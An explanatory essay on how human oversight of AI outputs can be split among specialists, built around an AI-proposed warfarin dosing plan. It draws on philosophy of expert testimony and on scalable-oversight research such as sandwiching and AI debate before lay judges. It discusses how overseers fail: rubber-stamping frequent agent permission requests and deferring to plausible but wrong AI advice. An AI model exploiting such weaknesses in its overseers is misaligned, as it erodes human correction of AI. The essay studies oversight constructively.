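# Who Should Judge Which AI Output: Dividing Oversight Among Specialists

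## Why can no single person judge everything an AI produces?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight of AI broadly, as any mechanism by which humans monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. According to the paper, the European Union's AI Act requires that overseers be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, and reverse or disregard them. To do this, an overseer must be able to tell a good output from a bad one.

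People's verdicts on AI outputs have several uses. In training, developers turn verdicts into a reward, so that the model learns to produce more of what its judges approved. In evaluation, developers, buyers or regulators use verdicts on a sample of outputs to assess how good a system is. In everyday use, someone approves or rejects a single output before anyone acts on it. A mistaken approval in everyday use lets one bad output through, but in training it can do more damage because the model learns from it.

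Overseers may lack the time, depth or breadth of knowledge to judge an AI's output. Some have too little time, like the users Mitchell and colleagues describe, whose AI agents (programs that carry out many steps on their own) request permission so often that the users stop paying attention to what they approve. Others do not know the field well enough to follow the question, however long they look. Even overseers with enough time and depth may lack breadth, because the output involves fields they never studied. Extra staff and longer deadlines help with time, but they do little for depth or breadth unless the new people know things the first overseer does not. If they do, somebody has to decide who judges what.

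Evaluators' lack of breadth is easy to overlook. *Deep Academic Survey* (2026) describes a program that writes academic literature surveys and reports an evaluation of its work by three outside AI researchers. All three judged every topic, including nine outside computer science. They assessed how well the literature supported the text, how the text was organized and how it read. The paper acknowledges that the evaluation did not include a subject specialist for each topic and that the evaluators were not asked to verify every technical claim. A high score from such a panel is decent evidence about the quality of the writing but weaker evidence about the science.

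### Specialists, routers and laypeople

An *oversight question* is a question about an AI output that someone must answer before anybody trusts, uses or rewards the output. A *specialist* is a person whose judgment is reliable in a narrow field and not much better than anyone else's outside it. The *router* determines who answers each oversight question. It can be a head of department, a rule ("every dosing change goes to the pharmacy") or a computer program.

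A *layperson* is someone who lacks the knowledge to answer a given oversight question. The term is relative to the question, so a professor of pharmacology is a layperson about database software. The specialist and the router both act on behalf of the layperson, who has to accept the verdict without being able to check it.

### A plan to change how a hospital doses a blood thinner

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system for a plan to change how it doses warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. Too much warfarin causes bleeding, and too little lets clots form. Doctors track the effect with a blood test, the international normalized ratio (INR), which rises as the blood clots more slowly. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, classes drugs like warfarin as high-risk in *R3 Report Issue 19* (2018), partly because the dosing is complex and the monitoring often insufficient.

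The plan comes back with a new dosing rule, an analysis of patient records in its favor, a program to run the rule inside the hospital's record system, and a recommended INR target. It raises at least these oversight questions:

| Oversight question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the dose safe for patients whose genes make them sensitive to warfarin? | Pharmacologist |
| Does the rule allow for other drugs the patient takes? | Pharmacologist |
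| Did the new rule cause the better results, or did the patients differ from the start? | Statistician |
| What does the plan's "accuracy" figure measure? | Statistician |
| What dose does the program suggest when a test result is missing? | Software engineer |
| Can the program attach one patient's result to another patient's record? | Software engineer |
| How many extra bleeds are worth accepting to prevent one clot? | Someone able to weigh bleeding against clotting |

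Real systems raise similar questions. *AI-WAR* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested warfarin-management software on 400 patients at two hospitals in Changsha, China. In the matched groups, patients managed with the software spent a median of 81.3% of the time in their target INR range, compared with 48.7% under usual care. That difference looks decisive to a hospital director.

A statistician would be more cautious. The patients chose their own group, and although Li and colleagues matched the groups afterwards on age, sex, weight, diagnoses and similar traits, matching cannot correct for unrecorded differences, such as how carefully patients take their pills. They suggest that more frequent monitoring may have helped the software group, but their table shows almost the same number of INR tests in the two matched groups (1,210 and 1,223). The same table reports 18 adverse events in one group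 and 37 in the other as 9.6% and 19.7%. Those percentages fit groups of 188 patients, but the matched groups had 118 each. The accuracy figure also needs care, because a predicted dose counted as accurate if it fell within 20% of what the physician prescribed, and the physicians prescribed with an earlier model's suggestions in front of them.

None of that would help with the pharmacology. Li and colleagues compared two dosing models, and the simpler one predicted stable doses with 84.0% accuracy overall. Among patients with a normal response to warfarin the figure was 88.5%, and among genetically sensitive patients it fell to 53.6%. The average gives no hint of the drop, and a reader has to know that warfarin response depends heavily on two genes before it occurs to him or her to ask. (The more complex model held up much better, at 93.2% and 92.9%.)

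The software engineer has different questions to answer, because a correct dose can still reach the wrong patient. On the INR target, the model the software ran during the trial suggested too high a dose in 27.9% of cases and too low a dose in 5.5%. Whether that imbalance is tolerable depends on how bad a bleed is compared with a clot, which is not a question of pharmacology alone.

Many clinical pharmacologists know statistics, but far fewer can also audit the code. A hospital that found one who could would still need a different expert if the AI's next plan concerned radiotherapy.

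Medical training by itself may not be enough even for the drug questions. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, gave three doctors the same 70 chatbot answers to real drug queries from a German university hospital. A doctor in the first year of practice found factual errors in 45.7% of the answers, one with four years' experience in 32.9%, and a clinical pharmacologist with 23 years' experience in 55.7%. The rate did not rise steadily with experience, and with only one doctor at each level, personal strictness could explain the whole pattern. The chatbot was ChatGPT 3.5, so the error rates are out of date.

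### Why generalists are getting scarcer

*The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi, 2007) analyzed author counts for 19.9 million research papers and 2.1 million patents. Teams had gained on solo authors in nearly every field. In science and engineering the average paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000.

Larger teams do not prove that people have become more specialized, because cheap communication, expensive equipment and looser habits about who counts as an author would also increase measured team size. Jones made a more direct argument for specialization in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. People can respond by studying longer or by specializing more narrowly, in which case they need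 collaborators. Jones found signs of all this in data on American inventors, who over time became older at their first patent, less likely to switch fields and more likely to work in teams.

This evidence concerns people who make things, and judging might be easier than making. For some work it clearly is, since anyone can see that a bridge has fallen down. The oversight questions about the warfarin plan are harder, because someone who does not know what to look for cannot tell a flawed dosing rule from a sound one.

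### How much specialists see that others miss

The best-known measurement of this gap comes from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues designed in 2023 to be hard to answer by searching the web. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognized in retrospect. Highly skilled non-experts got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing. They had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour per question on average, so lack of time probably doesn't explain their low score.

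AI systems have since outscored both groups. The best model scored 39% when GPQA appeared, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that leading models exceeded the expert range within roughly a year. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, which uses the 198 hardest questions. Vals AI has stopped running its *GPQA Diamond* test on new models because scores have saturated.

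The human and machine figures are not strictly comparable, because the human ones cover all 448 questions and the machine ones cover only the Diamond subset, which keeps only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly. Still, the AI clearly scores higher, and this makes oversight harder. Someone who would do little better than guess on these questions has almost no way to pick out the few that the AI gets wrong. In some experiments, AI judges now also outperform human ones, which affects when a person should judge at all.

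Answering exam questions is also a different task from judging AI output, and the studies that directly compare lay and expert judges are smaller and messier. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 trained writers and 131 lay readers to choose between unlabeled human and AI passages in the style of well-known authors. When the AI worked from a prompt alone, the writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases, while the lay readers preferred the AI's. The lay readers mostly cited flow and clarity, and the writers cited narrative voice and the effect of particular images. After the researchers trained the models further on each author's complete works, the writers chose the AI passage 62% of the time. The two groups judged differently, but matters of taste have no answer key to show that the writers judged better, and the writers had also written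 the human passages.

Medicine has firmer standards. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), 300 non-experts gave similar ratings to doctors' answers and to AI answers that physicians had marked as inaccurate, and many said they would follow the AI's advice. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated newer models' answers to patients' questions, and the laypeople's ratings were favorable throughout. The physicians scored accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople scored trustworthiness and clarity, so the study cannot show how often a layperson trusted an answer that a physician would have rejected.

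Crowd workers' ratings of summaries are even worse. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), their agreement with experts was 0.02 for coherence and −0.35 for consistency, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But the workers barely distinguished one criterion from another, which suggests carelessness at least as much as ignorance.

Even within a single discipline, how well a person knows the specific topic may affect their judgment. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had researchers judge AI-written reports, first on questions near their expertise and then on questions they had written themselves about topics they knew intimately. An AI judge's overall scores for the same reports matched the researchers' preferences in 65.0% of comparisons on the first set of questions and 57.3% on the second. When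 the researchers reviewed disagreements about which passages were relevant, they deferred to the AI judge more often on the topics they knew less well. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the study had five annotators and used different questions in the two settings. If the pattern holds up, a router that sends a question to someone in roughly the right field may produce a verdict that leans towards the AI judge's.

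### Strengthening one judge instead

Instead of dividing the questions among several people, we could keep a single judge and use AI assistance to supply the knowledge they lack. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to test this, based on a proposal by Ajeya Cotra called *sandwiching*. The experimenter picks a task on which an AI model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than specialists. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the specialists, who only grade the result at the end. The participants are in the position everyone would be in with an AI more capable than all human experts, except that the specialists can still check whether they went wrong.

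Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version, using existing answer keys in place of specialists. One task used MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many school and professional subjects. Participants scored 57.2% alone and 75.4% after chatting with an unreliable AI assistant, whose own best score was 65.6%. Estimated expert accuracy was 90%. A second task tested the effect of limited time by giving people five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words. The assistant's help raised their accuracy from 48.6% to 76.8%.

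Assistance therefore closed about half the gap to the experts on MMLU. It also raised participants' average confidence from 54% to 80%, but they were sometimes overconfident. When their pooled vote was as confident as the scale allowed, it was correct 81% of the time. Some participants accepted false claims because the assistant sounded plausible and they knew too little to object. Only four people's results counted for each task, and they saw the right answer after every question, which real overseers do not. The design also requires a model weaker than the specialists, and the leading models no longer meet that requirement on GPQA.

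AI advice can help specialists too, but it can also mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of clinical cases correctly on their own and 82.6% with a language model's advice. When the advice was wrong, they resisted it 92% of the time if it came without a supporting citation, but only 35% of the time if it came with a citation that seemed to support it.

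A judge who uses an AI assistant relies on AI for the knowledge needed to check AI. A pharmacologist who reviews the dosing rule brings knowledge that didn't come from AI. The pharmacologist may well use an AI assistant too, but is more likely to notice when it is wrong. However, the hospital's director, who cannot follow the pharmacology, now has to trust the pharmacologist's judgment.

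## When is it reasonable to accept a judgment one cannot check?

A hospital director who accepts the pharmacologist's verdict on the warfarin plan believes that the dose is safe without having the pharmacologist's reasons. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) describes the structure of this kind of belief: one person (the director) has good reasons to believe that another (the pharmacologist) has good reasons to believe a claim (that the dose is safe). *Epistemic dependence* means relying on someone else's reasons for a belief when one does not have those reasons or cannot assess them.

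Hardwig assumes that B has not done the research, might never be able to learn how, cannot judge A's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig still thinks B's belief is rational, because insisting on thinking everything through for oneself would be worse. There is far too much to learn, so people who did this would hold crude and untested beliefs about most things. And if it were irrational to take an expert's word, people would become less rational as their society learned more, which seems absurd.

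B's reasons concern A rather than the dose, so Hardwig argues that they add nothing to the case for p. One could object that a reliable person's opinion is itself evidence, as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature. Hardwig allows that the word "evidence" is open to dispute, but insists that B's reasons depend on A's. So if the director signs the plan below the pharmacologist, the second signature does not add a second assessment of the dose.

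Hardwig argues that laypeople may raise objections, but the expert decides whether an objection is any good, and a layperson may have to accept that it fails "even though it still seems good to him". The exceptions are personal objections, such as that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. These matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument itself.

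Scientists also depend on one another in this way. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics article with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five regional groups then analyzed it and found 47 events of interest. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number. All 99 were experimentalists, and none could have revised the theory if the result required it.

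### Character and incentives

In 1991 Hardwig returned to the question of what makes A worth believing. According to Rolin's *Trust in Science*, Hardwig lists four qualities: honesty, competence, conscientiousness and the ability to assess one's own knowledge. Even competence depends partly on character, because learning a field and keeping up with it takes discipline. Self-assessment is especially important when several specialists divide the work. If the router mistakenly sends a pharmacologist a question about database software, and the pharmacologist answers it as confidently as one about dosing, the director gets no warning of the mistake.

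Hardwig argues that good incentives cannot make character unnecessary, because there are no "people-proof" institutions. Rolin also reports Karen Frost-Arnold's argument that incentives give selfish scientists reason to be honest only if someone always detects misconduct and punishes it effectively. Peer reviewers do not audit every stage of a study, and universities and journals can often enforce discipline only locally. Rolin concludes that evidence about a person and evidence about institutions supplement each other. A hospital director would want to know both whether the pharmacologist is careful and what happens to pharmacologists who approve things they haven't read.

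*Science Without Trust* (Machery, 2025) questions whether scientists need to trust one another. Machery defines trusting a colleague as assuming that the colleague has good reasons for a claim, and relying on a colleague as assuming only that the colleague is able to have good reasons and is trying to have them. Baseball managers rely on their best hitters without trusting them to hit, since even they fail more often than they succeed. A lost hiker may likewise rely on a stranger's uncertain directions and ask again at the next opportunity.

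Machery's argument is about scientists, not the public, but the hiker's policy suits many oversight questions. A hospital could try the new dosing rule on one ward, watch the blood tests and keep the old rule ready. It could not do this with a decision that is hard to reverse. A layperson who relies on someone else's judgment also still has to find evidence that the person is competent and has good intentions.

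### Does a listener need evidence about the speaker?

Philosophers disagree about whether people need such evidence before they believe what they are told. Tyler Burge thinks we are entitled to accept what someone presents as true if we understand it and have no stronger reason against it. Richard Foley likewise thinks it reasonable to let other people's opinions influence us without special information that those people are reliable. But *reductionists* think the listener needs enough evidence that the speaker is trustworthy.

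*Experts* (Goldman 2001) suggests that Burge and Foley hold their views partly because reductionism looks hopeless, since nobody seems to have personally checked enough claims to infer that people are generally reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anti-reductionists also object that reductionism is too individualist, because it grants knowledge only to people who evaluate testimony on their own. Goldman tentatively answers the first worry by suggesting that the evidence may be easier to get than it looks. A small child who hears adults talk about a cat they are looking at could conclude that speakers usually know what they are talking about.

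The dispute matters less for oversight than one might expect, because both sides agree that evidence about a speaker can change whether a listener should believe them. In Goldman's example, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone describes the passing traffic. When you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, you lose any right you had to believe the descriptions. A default right to believe speakers also doesn't help a listener choose between two experts who contradict each other. Burge's version covers only claims that the listener understands, which leaves out some of the most specialized judgments.

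But the child's evidence is about people. An AI can describe a drug interaction fluently whether or not it has the facts right, so we can learn little about when to believe it from a lifetime of listening to people. Even someone who accepts Burge's default for human speakers could reasonably ask for test results before extending it to an AI.

### Goldman's reply to Hardwig

Goldman disagrees with Hardwig about whether a layperson's trust in experts is blind. Hardwig's 1991 paper calls this trust "at least partially blind" but, as Goldman points out, later drops the "partially". Completely blind trust would have no rational justification. Goldman replies that a layperson who lacks the expert's reasons may still have other reasons for thinking that the expert's reasons are good.

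For example, the director may be unable to evaluate a study of warfarin metabolism but able to watch a debate about it. If the pharmacologist answers every objection from the AI vendor's consultant, and the consultant never answers the pharmacologist's, that is some evidence that the pharmacologist knows more. It isn't conclusive, because a practiced debater can seem better informed than they are. Goldman does not claim that laypeople always have such evidence or that it is easy to get.

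The two philosophers are closer than this exchange suggests, since Hardwig's formula also gives B reasons to believe something about A. He is just more pessimistic about how much those reasons can justify. In his view, a layperson's questions expose only the more obvious quacks, and asking several doctors about a cardiologist just means depending on more doctors. Trust in experts does seem "partially blind," and how blind depends on the evidence available about the expert. That evidence is most limited when experts disagree or when only insiders can recognize a good one.

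People may also draw odd conclusions from the evidence they do have. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan a course schedule with a simulated academic advisor. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule, but in some versions the advisor first missed an invalid course. Participants who saw the mistake trusted the advisor less and were less willing to use it again. But they did not trust an AI assistant more when it visibly helped correct the mistake.

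It is reasonable to trust an advisor less after a mistake, but the assistant should arguably have gained some trust for catching it. The study covered a single interaction with modest stakes, so trust in the assistant might have grown over repeated interactions. If the pattern is general, specialists have a reason to hide corrections, and a layperson who never sees corrections loses one of the better signs of conscientiousness.

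### Chains of dependence

Most plans depend on several experts at once. Hardwig describes a chain in which two people each supply a premise, and others combine the premises without being able to check either. Nobody has all the evidence for the conclusion. He says we can either accept that people can know things secondhand, or say that only the group knows the conclusion, in which case its members may say "we know" but not "I know".

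Elijah Millgram is more pessimistic about the same situation. According to *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy* (Nguyen, 2018), he argues that a single practical conclusion may depend on reasoning from many fields. A recommendation about shielding for a nuclear reactor may start from premises in particle physics, use inferences from chemistry and end in nuclear engineering. Each field has its own standards for a good argument, and no one can follow every step.

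Simple arithmetic shows how quickly the risk grows. Suppose a warfarin dose is right only if five specialists each answer one question correctly, each is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five are right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77, or 77%.

With ten links, the chance of a correct answer is about 60%. For five links to reach 95%, each specialist would have to be right about 99% of the time. If the router also has a 5% chance of sending one of the questions to the wrong person, and that spoils the answer, the five-link figure falls from 77% to about 74%.

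Assuming independence is not especially pessimistic here. All five specialists would be right 95% of the time if they always made their mistakes on the same plans, and 75% of the time if no two specialists ever made a mistake on the same plan. Shared mistakes are a problem when several people answer the same question, because the others can no longer catch them. The 77% is the chance that all five specialists are right, which differs from the chance that the final dose is safe because some mistakes are harmless and a later specialist may notice an earlier one's mistake.

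However, the calculation leaves out mistakes that fall between fields. Millgram worries particularly about *defeaters*, facts that undermine an argument, because people stop recognizing them once the argument leaves their own field. Suppose the pharmacologist approves a rule that adjusts the dose to the patient's latest INR blood test. The engineer confirms that when a result is missing, the program uses the previous one, as the specification requires. Both are right about the question they were asked, but the previous result may be three weeks old. Wilholt makes the related point in *Collaborative Research, Scientific Communities, and the Social Diffusion of Trustworthiness* that a research group's trustworthiness depends on more than the trustworthiness of its individual members.

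Millgram proposes putting people trained in conceptual analysis between the fields as translators. Nguyen thinks laypeople already have some indirect control. They cannot follow aeronautical engineering, but they can see that planes rarely crash, so they can trust the engineers and the sciences the engineers depend on. This works well for fields with a long public record of results, but less well for a plan that combines familiar fields in a new way, because the combination has no record yet.

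### How far to defer

Suppose the director has good reason to trust the pharmacologist but still thinks the dose looks too high. According to *preemptionism*, which *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) traces to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, the director's own opinion should count for nothing, because the authority's verdict replaces the layperson's own reasons. On the *total evidence* view, which Jennifer Lackey and others defend, the layperson should give the verdict heavy weight but consider it together with everything else they know.

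The main argument for preemption is based on track records. Suppose the director would answer yes-or-no dosing questions correctly 60% of the time and the pharmacologist 90%, and their mistakes are independent. They would disagree on 42 questions out of 100, and the pharmacologist would be right on 36 of those. A director who always deferred would be right 90% of the time, while one who kept their own answer in a random half of the disagreements would be right only 75% of the time.

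That result depends on the director choosing at random which disagreements to win. A director who could tell which six to win would do better than the pharmacologist alone. But the odds start at six to one against the director, so a reason for overruling the pharmacologist has to be more than six times as likely to come up when the director is right as when the director is wrong. Knowing that the ward's scales have been reading too heavy might meet that standard, but a feeling that the dose looks high won't.

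Lange reviews the usual objections to preemption and argues that they are stronger for AI. An authority can miss something that the layperson knows, and users impressed by an AI's record may assume that it has considered everything. Preemption can also trap people who have learned to trust a bad authority, and Lange thinks an AI gives fewer signs of trouble, such as hesitation, than a person does. Finally, a doctor who drops their own reasoning for an unexplained output is left with none. The last two objections fit an image classifier better than a current language model, which can express doubt and give reasons on request, though those reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer.

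Lange's own proposal is a total evidence view for AI systems that have proved more reliable than their users in some field. Users should defer to such a system unless at least one of four conditions holds:

- the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

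In practice this view is closer to preemption than its name suggests, because the user defers when none of the conditions holds. A preemptionist could accept the first two conditions, which concern whether the system is an authority on the question. The main disagreement is over the fourth, and the user can reduce it by telling the authority the missing fact and asking again. Lange suggests doing this with an AI, and the director can do it with the pharmacologist. If the pharmacologist hears about the faulty scales and still approves the dose, the director has little evidence left to weigh against that judgment.

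The choice matters more when the pharmacologist is checking an AI with a better record than their own. Under preemption, the pharmacologist should believe the AI. That may be good advice about what to believe, but a reviewer who reports the AI's answer as their own verdict has not checked it. Lange similarly argues that human oversight requires someone engaged enough to notice when one of the four conditions holds, and that people who always defer may lose the skill to notice.

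A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still be useful. Suppose the AI is right on 98% of yes-or-no questions and the pharmacologist on 90%, again with independent mistakes. In 1,000 questions, the AI makes 20 mistakes. The two disagree on 116 questions, including 18 of the 20 the AI gets wrong. The AI is right on the other 98, so the pharmacologist should not overrule it on all 116, but a second look at those questions could catch most of its mistakes. Real reviewers would probably catch fewer, because questions that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. They would catch none if they saw the AI's answer first and adopted it, so the pharmacologist should write down an answer before seeing the AI's.

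## How can a layperson tell which specialist to trust?

Suppose the hospital's pharmacologist rejects the warfarin dosing rule as unsafe, while the AI vendor's consultant, also a pharmacologist, says it is safe. The director cannot believe both and does not know enough pharmacology to judge between them. Goldman calls this the *novice/2-expert problem*, which is whether a layperson can justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts more than the other without first becoming an expert.

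Another pharmacologist would have an easier time. They could check the two colleagues' answers against their own, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls *calibration*. The director has no opinions about drug metabolism worth checking anyone against. Still, a juror who did not see a crime can find out whether a witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman looks for comparable evidence about experts and lists five sources of it:

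- the arguments the two experts give;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals by "meta-experts" (people who assess experts), including credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

### Judging the arguments

Some statements in an expert's argument are *esoteric*, meaning they belong to the field and a layperson cannot tell whether they are true. Others are *exoteric*, meaning a layperson can check them. "The new rule raises the dose for patients under 60" is exoteric because the director can read the rule, but "Those patients clear the drug faster" is esoteric.

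An argument gives a listener *direct* justification if the listener can see that the premises are true and that they support the conclusion. Experts' arguments rarely do this for laypeople, who can't check most of the premises or judge how strongly they support the conclusion. Goldman is more hopeful about *indirect* justification, where the listener infers which of two experts knows more by watching how they argue. For example, a director might notice that only one of the pharmacologists ever answers the other's objections, and infer that this one knows more.

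Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, describes someone who rejects evolution and says there are no transitional fossils. A paleontologist lists a series of them, from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats that there are none. A listener who knows no paleontology can tell that the denier hasn't answered the paleontologist. But Anderson admits that if the denier had falsely claimed that two of the fossils were reptiles, the answer would have had the form of a rational reply. Checking whether someone replies to objections therefore helps a layperson spot people who ignore them, but not people who make up answers.

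Real debates can also favor the wrong person. On a German talk show in January 2019, two professors disagreed about whether nitrogen oxides, which diesel cars emit, are harmful near the legal limit. Grundmann writes in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* that the chest specialist Dieter Köhler was quick-witted and had common sense on his side, while the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann argued awkwardly and cited countless studies. Köhler came across as slightly more convincing. But Wichmann did research on the subject, which Köhler had never done, and most researchers agreed with Wichmann. Grundmann concludes that skill in debate deserves hardly any weight, though this is only one anecdote.

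### Experiments with debates before lay judges

AI researchers have tested this more systematically, because debate between AI systems is one proposed way of supervising them. The early results were poor. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people arguments for a right and a wrong answer and a short time to look at the text. The arguments did not make them more accurate.

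Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges answered questions about a story they had not read. Two people who had read it argued in front of the judge, one for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and both could reveal short quotations. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from only one informed person, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When there was only one informed person, 52% of the judges' errors came from that person obscuring the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent can bring such evidence back up. Mistakes by the honest debater caused 46% of the errors in the debates, which suggests that better debaters would help.

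Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help, and more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Persuasive skill was probably more useful to the debater arguing for the truth, who had better quotations to choose from.

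The judges in these experiments mainly lacked information, and they could understand the right quotation once they had it. In Goldman's terms, the debaters turned an esoteric question into an exoteric one. But a director who reads a genuine quotation from a paper on drug metabolism may still not understand it. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Zachary Kenton and colleagues, 2024) supports this distinction between lacking information and lacking expertise, although the judges were weaker language models, not people. On every task, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser assigned at random to argue for the right or wrong answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, and gave mixed results otherwise.

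How much advice helps also depends on what the judge already believes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge disputed claims about Covid-19 with the help of AI advisers. Two opposed advisers helped more than a single adviser did, but people who already held mainstream views benefited more than skeptics.

So debate seems most useful when the layperson lacks facts they could understand, and less useful when they lack the training to understand them. In the main experiments, one of the two debaters was also always defending the right answer, which made judging easier than it would be in the hospital, where both pharmacologists could be wrong.

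### Interests and credentials

It makes sense to trust an expert who has no reason to mislead over one who does. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports funded by nonprofit organizations, 38% reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies may have funded work mainly on their more promising drugs, so the gap isn't necessarily due to distortion. Either way, a reader learns less from a favorable report when a drug company paid for it, because company-funded reports are rarely unfavorable.

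The vendor pays its consultant, so the director has a reason to discount the consultant's approval. However, the hospital's pharmacologist may care more about avoiding blame for a bleed than about getting credit for an improvement, which is a reason to reject too much. Often both experts have interests, so the layperson has to decide whose are worse. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to find. Goldman's example is a research community that exaggerates its evidence to outsiders because it competes with other fields for money. Asking more members of that community would not reveal the exaggeration.

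Credentials are easier to look up. Anderson ranks people, from lowest to highest, as laypeople, scientists from other fields, scientists trained in the field, active researchers, and leaders whose work others build on. She thinks anyone who can use a search engine can place a person in this ranking, and that the weight of a person's testimony rises steeply near the top.

The ladder should be applied carefully when an AI's output spans several fields. Anderson ranks a statistician who judges the use of statistics in another field below everyone with a doctorate in that field. This makes sense when the question is whether a drug works, all things considered. But when the question is whether the warfarin analysis compared similar patients, statistics is the relevant field, and a leading pharmacologist ranks closer to the bottom.

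Credentials also go out of date. Grundmann mentions the virologist Peter Duesberg, who was famous before he disputed that a virus causes AIDS. Credentials rarely settle long public disputes either, since both sides can usually find someone distinguished who agrees with them.

### Do more experts on one side make it more likely to be right?

The director might ask more pharmacologists and go with the majority. How much each additional opinion should count depends on how it came about, which Goldman shows with Bayes' theorem. In its odds form, the theorem tells us to multiply the odds we started with by a ratio:

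new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of this evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose the director starts with even odds that the rule is safe, and an expert who is right 80% of the time says it is. The expert would say so 80% of the time if the rule were safe and 20% of the time if it were not. The ratio is 4, so the odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If a second, fully independent expert with the same accuracy agrees, the odds rise by another factor of 4, to 16 to 1, or about 94%.

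Now suppose the second expert always copies the first. Once the first has called the rule safe, the second is certain to do the same, whether or not the rule is safe. The ratio is 1 ÷ 1, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 no matter how many more copiers agree.

This can happen even if the second expert doesn't always copy the first. Someone who repeats the first expert's opinion 40% of the time, whether or not it is correct, adds nothing when they agree. Goldman calls this person a *non-discriminating reflector*. For a second opinion to count, the second expert must be more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. For example, an expert who copies half the time and otherwise judges independently with 80% accuracy would agree 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% when the first is wrong. Their agreement multiplies the odds that the first is right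 by 1.5, to 6 to 1.

A minority can therefore outweigh a majority. If five experts approve the rule but four of them copied the fifth, together they provide odds of only 4 to 1 in favor. Two independent experts who reject it provide odds of 16 to 1 against, so the director's combined odds are 4 to 1 against the rule.

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the principle behind this argument, that non-independent opinions add nothing. Coady argues that the principle is not true in general, that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that the examples that make it look plausible (a guru with slavish followers, a rumor that people pass on) are unconvincing. Coady ends with a qualified defense of giving weight to how many experts hold each view.

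The principle can fail because people often choose whom to copy. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* discusses a related argument by Jennifer Lackey. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer on a logic exam. If he first considered whether Beth was good at logic, his copying is evidence that she is, even if he never looked at the problem.

Suppose, for example, that the director thinks an expert is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or just guessing (right 50% of the time). If the expert approves an output, the odds that it is correct are 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1. Now suppose a colleague adopts the expert's view without studying the question. If this colleague copies good experts 80% of the time and guessers only 20% of the time, the odds rise to about 4.6 to 1. Adding more such colleagues can never raise the odds above 9 to 1, because they are all repeating one expert's view and even a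 good expert is wrong one time in ten. The odds can go higher than that if enough independent experts approve the output.

Coady is right that a follower's opinion can count as evidence, but this doesn't refute Goldman's condition. The selective colleague meets that condition because he tends to follow good experts, so he is more likely to agree when the expert is right than when the expert is wrong.

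Barnett also shows that opinions can be redundant even if nobody copies anybody. In his example, one person determines the sex of chicks by how they move their heads, and millions of others go by how they strut. Both methods are 90% reliable, and everyone applies them perfectly. If the first person says a chick is female and the millions say it is male, the odds are about even, because the millions all use the same method. Barnett proposes that an opinion adds nothing when we could have predicted it with certainty from one we already had. Similarly, ten pharmacologists who look up a dose in the same table add little more evidence than one.

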